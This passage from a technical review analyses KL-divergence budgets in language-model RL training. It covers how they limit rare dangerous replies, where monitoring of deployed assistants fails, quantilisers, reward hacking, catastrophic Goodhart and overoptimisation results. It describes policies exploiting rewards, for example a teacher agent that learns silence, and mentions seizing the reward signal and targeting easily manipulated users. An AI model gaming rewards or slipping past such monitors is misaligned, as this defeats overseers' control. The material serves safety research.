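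Another option, which takes more computation, is to calculate the full sum over the vocabulary at each token. DeepSeek does this in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to train one model to match more than ten specialist models. It measures divergence from these teachers rather than from a reference policy, but the calculation is the same. Estimates from single tokens had made the gradient noisy and often destabilised training. The full sum removes the noise from sampling each token, though the texts themselves are still sampled. To save memory, DeepSeek stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and reconstructs the probabilities of more than 100,000 tokens only when it needs them.

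### Clipping extreme values

Many training programs also clip large log ratios, because a single rare reply that is far more likely under one model than the other can dominate a batch's average. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse the effect of limiting the log ratio of a whole reply to between −τ and τ. Their upper bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, so lowering τ tightens the bound. But clipping also introduces a bias that more data doesn't reduce. If one reply in 1,000 has a log ratio of 100 and the rest are close to zero, the divergence is about 0.1 nats, but with τ = 10 the estimate converges to about 0.01.

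Clipping thresholds vary widely. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits each token's log ratio to ±20 and its KL term to ±10, which affects only drastic changes. One variant in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) limits each token's log ratio to ±0.05 before adding them up. The three tokens in the first table would then count as 0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, a total of 0.05 nats instead of 0.88. Clipping this tightly may help training, but the total then barely reflects a large change that depends on a few decisive tokens. The variant also logs a clipped statistic, so checking a budget would require a separate calculation with the unclipped ratios.

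### Monitoring an assistant in use

After training, a developer can monitor drift by sampling conversations and calculating how likely the assistant's replies are under both the current policy and the reference. The result depends heavily on the unit. For example, a divergence of 100 nats over a conversation with ten 200-token replies averages 10 nats per reply and 0.05 per token. Cohen and colleagues set their budget for a whole conversation, while DeepSeek's training objective divides each reply's total by its length. Dividing by length can hide a change. If the assistant adds 200 tokens of filler to a reply, and the reference would have written them with the same probabilities, the reply's total stays at 10 nats but the figure per token falls from 0.05 to 0.025. A useful report therefore gives the total per reply or conversation and the average length.

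The probabilities must also match those of the system people use. Many assistants choose only from the most likely tokens, which makes each of those tokens more probable. If together they originally had 90% of the probability, cutting off the rest adds 0.105 to each log ratio, or 21 nats over 200 tokens, provided that the reference keeps its full vocabulary. If the developer restricts both models, the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the policy can choose a token that the reference cannot. Software can also change the probabilities. GLM-5's developers use different programs for training and for writing replies, and they exclude tokens from training when the two programs' probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, or 0.69 nats on a single token.

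An average over users can hide a large change for a few of them. Suppose that 1% of users get replies with a divergence of 5 nats, while the other 99% get the same replies as before. If everyone uses the assistant equally often, the average is

0.01 · 5 + 0.99 · 0 = 0.05 nats.

An average divergence of 0.05 nats could come from a small change for everyone, or from a divergence of 5 nats for 1% of users and none for the rest. At 0.05 nats, a typical reply is about 1.05 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, while at 5 nats it is about 148 times as likely. The average would not reveal this difference, even if the affected 1% were the users whom the assistant can most easily manipulate. To detect such a group, the developer needs figures for separate users or groups, such as the average among the 1% with the largest divergence. Estimates from a few replies are noisy, so some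 users will appear in that 1% by chance, and the developer should measure them again with new replies.

The sample must also contain enough users. With 100 prompts from 100 different users, there is a 37% chance that none comes from the affected 1%. Sampling 50 replies to each prompt gives 5,000 replies but leaves that chance unchanged, whereas 5,000 prompts from different users would include about 50 from the affected group. In a theoretical analysis, Tang and colleagues similarly conclude that sampling more replies per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts. No one seems to have published measurements of divergence for individual users of a deployed assistant, so it is unclear how much divergence varies between users in practice.

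Rare replies are a similar problem. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 replies and the reference gives it once in a trillion. That reply adds only 0.0018 nats to the divergence, so it would barely affect even an exact calculation, and a sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of missing it. A developer worried about a specific kind of reply should therefore search for it directly.

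Behaviour that the assistant has dropped is also hard to notice, because it no longer appears in the replies. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a policy can settle on a few "shortcut" replies that were already common under the reference without incurring a high penalty. It therefore also tracks KL(π0‖π), to see whether the policy still covers the reference's behaviour. A developer can monitor a deployed assistant the same way by having the reference answer a sample of prompts and checking how likely those answers are under the current policy.

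Finally, the average divergence shifts with what users ask, as it did when requests for feedback grew from 20% to 60% of prompts. If further training meanwhile raises the divergence on those requests from 0.51 to 0.70 nats, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.42. On a saved set of the original prompts, the newer assistant's average is only 0.14. Most of the increase therefore comes from the change in what people ask, although the assistant may have encouraged that change. The developer needs the old prompts to separate the two effects, and current prompts to measure how the assistant handles requests that nobody used to make.

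## What a budget of a given size guarantees

Staying within a KL budget limits how often a policy can do any particular thing, such as give a dangerous reply. The limit depends on the size of the budget and on how often the reference policy does the same thing. For rare behaviour, even a budget of a few nats allows a much higher rate than one might expect.

### The limit on a single event

Sort all possible replies into those that contain some event, such as dangerous instructions, and those that don't. Let p be the probability of the event under the reference and q its probability under the policy. The divergence between the two policies, looking only at whether the event occurs, is

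d(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Sorting replies into groups discards information, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. So d(q‖p) is at most KL(π‖π0), and a policy with a budget of ε can only reach values of q for which d(q‖p) ≤ ε. It can reach every such value by multiplying the reference probability of each reply in which the event occurs by q/p, and that of every other reply by (1 − q)/(1 − p), which gives a divergence of exactly d(q‖p).

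Solving for q gives the largest share of replies that can contain the event:

| Probability under the reference | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.47% | 4.3% | 39% |

Suppose an assistant gives a million replies a day, and its reference policy would give one dangerous reply a day. A budget of 0.1 nats allows the assistant to give up to about 12,000 dangerous replies a day.

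The limit is loose because the divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. At 1 nat, the one-in-a-million event can become about 95,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5. The event then occurs in 9.5% of replies, which adds 1.09 nats, and the other replies, which become slightly less likely, subtract 0.09. For the same reason, the limit is not much tighter for rarer events. Going from one in a million to one in a trillion only roughly halves the limit at 1 nat. Once the budget reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event, the event could occur in every reply.

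The shares that a budget permits are upper limits, and training may never reach them. To reach them, the policy would have to use its whole budget on this one event, which only makes sense if the reward strongly favours the event. But developers set budgets because they don't fully trust the reward, so they can't rely on it to keep the event rare.

A budget small enough to protect against rare events would allow almost no learning. To keep an event with a one-in-a-million probability from rising above ten in a million, the budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats. Under that budget, an assistant that opens 10% of its replies with praise could raise that share to at most 10.16%.

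The limit is weaker still if the budget applies to the average over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on 1% of prompts, and the one-in-a-million event could then appear in up to 76% of replies to those prompts.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest budget that would let a system reverse a recommendation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, considers companies that use a commercial model to advise on decisions and can change its prompts but not its training. Park treats the vendor's training as a KL budget on how far prompts can move the model's recommendations. To reverse a recommendation, the prompts must bring its probability below 50%. This takes at least 0.51 nats if the model normally makes the recommendation 90% of the time, 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. Park uses the budget as a diagnostic and doesn't claim that vendors set one.

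Park also points out that flexibility and safety compete for the same budget. Under the event limit, for example, the smallest budget that lets the probability of a recommendation fall from 99% to 50% is 1.61 nats. With that budget, the probability of a one-in-a-million reply can rise to about 15%.

### Capping the probability ratio

A cap on the probability ratio limits rare events much more tightly than a KL budget does. If no reply may become more than e^c times as likely as under the reference, no event can either, because the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its replies. With a cap of e, a one-in-a-million event can rise to 2.7 in a million, compared with about 95,000 in a million under a KL budget of 1 nat. A policy that stays within a cap of e^c also has a KL divergence of at most c, since the average log ratio cannot exceed the largest one, but a policy with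 a KL divergence of at most c can still exceed the cap.

The best-known method with such a cap is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016) as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a reward. A quantiliser ranks the reference's replies by reward and samples only from a top fraction of them, such as the top 1%, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each reply in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely, and the others are never chosen. The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the reference's, and the developer doesn't need to know what the harm is. No other policy under the same cap earns a higher average reward, because the quantiliser gives the best replies as much probability as the cap allows.

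Best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a similar cap. If the reference gives a dangerous reply with probability p, the chance that the selected reply is dangerous is at most np, because a dangerous reply must be among the n to be selected. With n = 16 and no ties, the divergence is ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats, and a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 16 in a million. Another policy with the same divergence could produce the event in 16.5% of its replies. A developer therefore cannot tell from the divergence alone how common a rare event has become, because that also depends on how the policy was trained or selected.

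A cap restricts useful rare behaviour just as tightly. If the reference gives the best answer to a question once in 1,000 replies, a cap of e limits that answer to 0.27% of replies, whereas a KL budget of 1 nat allows 22%. The cap also has to apply to whole replies, because a cap of e^0.05 on each token's ratio allows a ratio of e^10, about 22,000, over 200 tokens. Because the limit is a multiple of the reference's own rate, a quantiliser that samples from the top 1% offers no protection against harm that the reference does in 1% of its replies.

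### References that imitate people

A KL budget and a ratio cap both use the reference's behaviour as the baseline. For a language model, the reference is usually an imitation of people, learned from text they wrote. Cohen and colleagues argue that a budget measured from this imitation may not keep a policy close to how people themselves behave.

Training an imitator keeps the people's divergence from the imitator small, which mainly ensures that the imitator covers everything people do. A budget keeps the policy's divergence from the imitator small. Neither limits the policy's divergence from the people. Suppose that people always answer a question, while the imitator stays silent 5% of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.05 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly uses none of its budget, yet its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes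 stays silent, which people never do.

A better imitator would make fewer such mistakes in familiar situations. But in new situations it has too little evidence to rule out everything that people would never do, so a careful imitator must assign some probability to many kinds of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that it should need especially strong evidence to rule out simple behaviour, and that the highest-reward behaviour is often simple to describe. Reinforcement learning can then find this behaviour and make it common.

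They prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Take any program that predicts the trusted people. A somewhat longer program makes identical predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts whatever earns a high reward. Before the event, no data can distinguish the two programs, so their relative weights stay the same. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, such programs have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when the event happens. A policy that then switches entirely to seeking reward diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats, or 13.9 nats for 20 extra bits. (The theorem as printed divides by ln 2, which gives a looser bound than the proof.)

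According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. The divergence this requires depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward. It doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved, how much data the imitator saw, or how long the policy goes on seeking reward afterwards.

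More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also copy the imitator until such an event occurs, without using any of its budget.

The theorem does not show that ordinary training would find such a policy. To conclude that the policy would be harmful, one must also assume that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, for instance because the surest way to get such reward is to take control of the reward signal.

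### A teacher who says nothing

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. A classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, with the built-in budget set to 10 or 20 nats.

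The teachers learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. Short turns also left room for more of these rewards in an episode. With 20 nats, the agent used a large part of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. Continuing the silence used little more, because Mixtral tends to continue a pattern already set in the conversation. The agent also used some of its budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it did not have enough budget to change the spacing or make the silence certain, but it still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

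This is consistent with the limit on a single event. If a pattern has total probability p under the reference, a policy can follow it every time with a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats, however many tokens the pattern covers. A pattern that the reference rarely starts but readily continues therefore adds little divergence after it has started.

The researchers also trained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence per token. The teacher gave empty replies about as often as in the shorter episodes with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

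GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the policy with less room to diverge:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10 nats | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Reference against 20 nats | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

The experiment shows that a budget of 10 or 20 nats can allow a simple, undesirable strategy. It had only seven runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward, and the judge was a language model. It also doesn't test whether high-reward behaviour is usually simple, because, as the researchers acknowledge, silence is simple for other reasons.

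They also did not measure how far the agents were from real teachers. They argue that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they conclude that the agent's divergence from real teachers must exceed 10 nats. This argument works for an agent that is always silent. For an agent that is silent in only half its conversations, reaching the same bound would require real teachers to be silent in fewer than about one in two billion conversations, which is harder to judge by intuition.

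### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted people's behavior that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action its lowest probability under any of them. Suppose one hypothesis is that people answer 90% of the time and stay silent 10% of the time, and another is that they always answer. The imitator then answers 90% of the time, never stays silent, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time.

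If the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A policy's divergence from the people is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a budget measured from the imitator also holds for the people. No finite budget therefore allows anything the people would never do. The developer can make it as likely as desired that the imitator keeps the true hypothesis by setting a low enough threshold for keeping hypotheses.

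This solves the problem of imitation, but KL divergence remains a loose constraint. If the people themselves make some dangerous mistake once in a million replies, a budget of 1 nat still allows the system to make it in up to 9.5% of replies.

There is also no practical way to build the imitator yet, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but where a mistake could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers all the important hypotheses. The system would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person's help, although in theory less and less often. Staying close to human behaviour could also prevent it from using superhuman abilities. Cohen and colleagues see the theorem's reliance on Solomonoff induction as the main limitation of their negative results.

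### Rewards with extreme errors

A budget limits particular events, but it does not necessarily limit how much a policy can gain from errors in the reward, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error, and ask how quickly very high scores become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail, the probability of a score above t, eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

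Suppose a policy gives 10/t of its probability to replies that score above t, and otherwise copies the reference. This raises the average score by about 10 or more, however large t is. The divergence depends on the tail:

| Score t | Policy's share of replies above t | Divergence with a heavy tail, t^−3 | Divergence with a light tail, e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
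| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy needs less divergence if it uses rarer, more extreme replies. The same is true for any number larger than 10, so no budget, however small, limits the average proxy reward. With a light tail, a divergence budget does limit it.

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference can hardly change its average, so the enormous score comes almost entirely from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that training brings no real improvement over the reference. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and the policy that training produces depends on the algorithm.

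Kwa and colleagues prove that, when tails are light and the error is independent of the true reward, a true reward with no upper limit rises without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. This can fail without independence. In their counterexample, only replies of ordinary quality have errors, so selecting for very high scores finds ordinary replies with large errors, and average quality ends up no higher than before.

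Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. The tail of its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026, so it was not an efficient way to inflate the reward. A more powerful search might still find one.

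These tests measured total scores, not errors, although a light tail in one suggests a light tail in the other. They also don't explain why optimisation can lower true quality in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, as in the counterexample, so light tails alone don't guarantee that a KL budget will work.

Clipping the reward rules out extreme scores but can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that stops accounting for huge gains and losses because its reward no longer reflects them.

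Quantilisers, which sample only from the reference's replies that score above a threshold, have a related problem. Kwa and colleagues also find that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the true reward back to the reference's average. The ratio cap still limits how much harm the quantiliser can do, but sampling from a smaller top fraction no longer improves its replies.

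### Penalising large ratios more heavily

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that runs from KL divergence to a ratio cap. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(π‖π0) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(π/π0)^(α − 1)],

where E is the average over replies from π. As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. A higher order gives large ratios more weight, so it limits rare events more tightly. For an event that the reference produces once in a million replies, the limits per million replies are:

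| Budget | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Cap on the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 12,000 | 325 | 1.1 |
| 1 nat | 95,000 | 1,300 | 2.7 |
| 10 nats | 763,000 | 148,000 | 22,000 |

The best policy under a Rényi budget also changes gradually with the order α. It usually drops replies whose reward r is below some threshold t and multiplies the probability of the others by a factor proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)). At order 2, this factor rises linearly with the reward, whereas the exponential tilt under a KL budget rises much faster. At very high orders, the factor is nearly the same for every reply above the threshold, so the policy is close to a quantiliser.

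Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget keeps the average proxy reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem covers tails that fall like e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ, but not power laws such as t^−3. Their bound doesn't shrink to zero as the budget does, so it rules out unlimited inflation but doesn't guarantee that a small budget keeps inflation small.

The experiments made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to ten. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score was much more stable and typically levelled off. The pattern was similar when the policy could exploit a reward model by producing meaningless token sequences. However, all the penalties had a coefficient of 1, and Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so higher orders penalized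 the same change in the policy at least as much. This could explain part of the benefit.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average probability ratio under the policy minus 1. A Rényi budget of order 2 is equivalent to a chi-squared budget, because D_2 = ln(1 + χ²). Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed χ² for learning from preference data, in work that was mainly theoretical. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it for reward hacking in general, which they define as optimising a proxy until the true reward is lower than under the reference. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation of ρ on the reference's behaviour, and prove that

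true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

with each gain over the reference measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations, but if χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The developer can calculate this bound without measuring the new policy's true reward, but needs a reliable estimate of the correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

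### Measuring where the actions lead

The divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, while the usual KL penalty compares only their choices of action in the situations that the new policy reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

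Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty in several simulations and in a language model. Higher true reward is better, and the figures are medians over five runs with the best coefficient for each method:

| Penalty | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
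| KL, actions only | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions only | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL, situations and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | Same as actions only |
| χ², situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | Same as actions only |

On the glucose and pandemic tasks, including the situations in the divergence made much more difference than switching from KL to χ². For the language model, χ² had an advantage of 0.13, but the standard deviation between KL runs was 0.27, so this result is weak evidence for replacing KL in chatbots. The researchers also chose the coefficients that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't measure.

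The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for systems that hold long conversations or use tools. The penalty that compares situations is harder to calculate because there is no direct formula for how often a policy reaches each one. They estimated it by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and using its output.

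A KL budget on actions can still limit where the actions lead if it covers the total over a whole episode. As with the tokens of a reply, the divergences at each step add up to the divergence between complete histories, provided that the environment responds by the same rules under both policies. The limit on a single event then applies to the patient's glucose as well. But 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, which is enough to let a one-in-a-million outcome happen 76% of the time.

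Some other measures give weaker protection than KL. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets a policy do something in 1% of its replies that the reference never does, which no finite KL budget allows. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

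Another approach is to change the reward and leave the policy free to move. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) considers a range of plausible rewards around the learned one and trains the policy to minimise its largest regret across that range. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward. The method uses KL divergence only to measure drift, which helps set the width of the range. In the paper's tests, the score from a separate reward model peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard algorithms. Because the method doesn't limit divergence, it doesn't guarantee that events that are rare under the reference policy stay rare.

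## What adaptation costs: reward, overoptimisation and forgetting

A tighter budget keeps more of the reference policy's behaviour but leaves less room to learn. Developers can measure this trade-off by saving copies of a model during training and plotting what each copy has gained or lost against its divergence from the reference. As divergence grows, true quality usually rises, levels off and then falls, a decline called overoptimisation. Old skills also tend to decline as divergence grows, but this relationship is less regular.

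### A model in place of human judges

Plotting true quality is expensive because people have to judge replies at every point on the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

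They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without any KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, whose divergence follows from n alone if there are no ties. Let u be the share of the reference's replies that score below a given reply. Under the reference, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, u has the density n · u^(n − 1), because any of the n can win and the other n − 1 must score lower. The log ratio of a winning reply is therefore ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Among winners, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

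KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and only 10.0 for best-of-60,000, because each further doubling of n adds just under 0.7 nats.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the initial policy's average score to zero and found that two simple formulas fitted the data:

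best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the gain has vanished | α/β | exp(α/β) |

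(α/2β is the distance at which the maximum score occurs, though one of the paper's captions gives it as the maximum score itself.) Because KL is the square of d, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL where its score peaks, and reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 7.4 (e²) times the KL where its score peaks.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the reference policy, so it must be wrong very close to that point and is a poor guide to tiny budgets.

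With a larger proxy reward model, the gold score peaked further from the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell as the proxy grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small drop in β makes a large difference. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. If β falls to 0.4, it peaks at 20.1 nats with a gain of 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

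Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. They conclude this because random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected true reward. The true gain would be smaller than the proxy gain, and half as large if the noise and the true reward had equal variances.

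The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge among 10 replies, a tornado among 100, and a pothole among 30,000. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and then 0.95, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34 and then rose to 0.55. A budget set at the average peak will therefore be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

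### Equal divergence, unequal optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and its gold score began to fall at a much higher divergence. KL divergence includes every change in the policy, even changes that affect neither reward, such as a preference for one synonym over another. Best-of-n only reweights the reference policy's replies by their scores. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

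Gao and colleagues conclude that KL measures optimisation well within one method but is a poor way to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues also found little benefit from a KL penalty. In runs with different penalty coefficients, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A higher coefficient made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. At equal divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores. That fits the theory, since the exponential tilt gives the most proxy reward for a given divergence, but the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they tested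 the penalty with only one policy size and one reward model size.

Even if a penalty only imitates early stopping, it can be useful in a system that never stops training. A developer who retrains an assistant every month has no final step at which to stop, but a limit on divergence can hold the policy near the chosen point on the curve.

Fresh feedback might move that point. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to training in k rounds, with a new proxy for each round. Suppose that each round covers a distance of d/k, that these distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. The gold score is then

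R = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k).

With k rounds, the peak moves to k times the original distance, which is k² times the original divergence. Four rounds would raise the best divergence from 7.4 to 118 nats in the example with β = 0.5. The researchers did not test this formula, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. It also assumes that every round's feedback comes from the same source of judgements, which would not be true if users had changed since the last round.

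The gold model was convenient, but it captures only the gap between a proxy and the judgements the proxy learned from. It does not capture any gap between people's judgements and what they want. If raters reward replies that only look right, the gold score can rise along with the proxy score while users get worse answers.

### The same hump in other methods

Direct alignment methods train a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They solve the exponential tilt for the reward, which for the best policy gives r = β · ln(π/π0) plus a constant, where β is again the penalty coefficient. The policy's own log ratio can then serve as the reward, and training raises it for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

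Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With a low β, which allows more divergence, most models did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse with further training.

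The methods and models differed in how soon this happened. IPO reached lower divergences than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation. Its loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two log ratios, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost immediately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A pilot run on a small model may therefore mislead a developer about a larger one, at least with direct alignment.

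Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as d increases than that they follow one exact formula.

A tight limit also affected what the models learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a summary alone predicted its log ratio better in small models and in models with a small budget. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest pattern in the data, here that people often prefer longer summaries. A model may therefore use up a small budget on making summaries longer before it learns anything subtler. An explicit correction for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

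A more recent comparison confirms that the best divergence depends on the method. When Wang and colleagues tested their regret-based training, they compared it with eight other methods on a model with half a billion parameters, without an explicit KL penalty in any run. A separate reward model, which the training never used, judged the results. The table gives six of the nine methods at their best points, with scores as improvements over the initial policy:

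| Method | Separate model's score | Training score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM, a reward model designed to resist hacking | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Training for the worst plausible reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Training for the worst plausible regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

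The last two methods peaked at nearly the same divergence and training score, but one improved the separate score almost twice as much. Across all nine methods, the peaks lay between 27 and 45 nats. A budget of 30 nats would have stopped PPO a little after its peak and InfoRM long before its own. These results come from one small model and one automated judge, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

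### Forgetting

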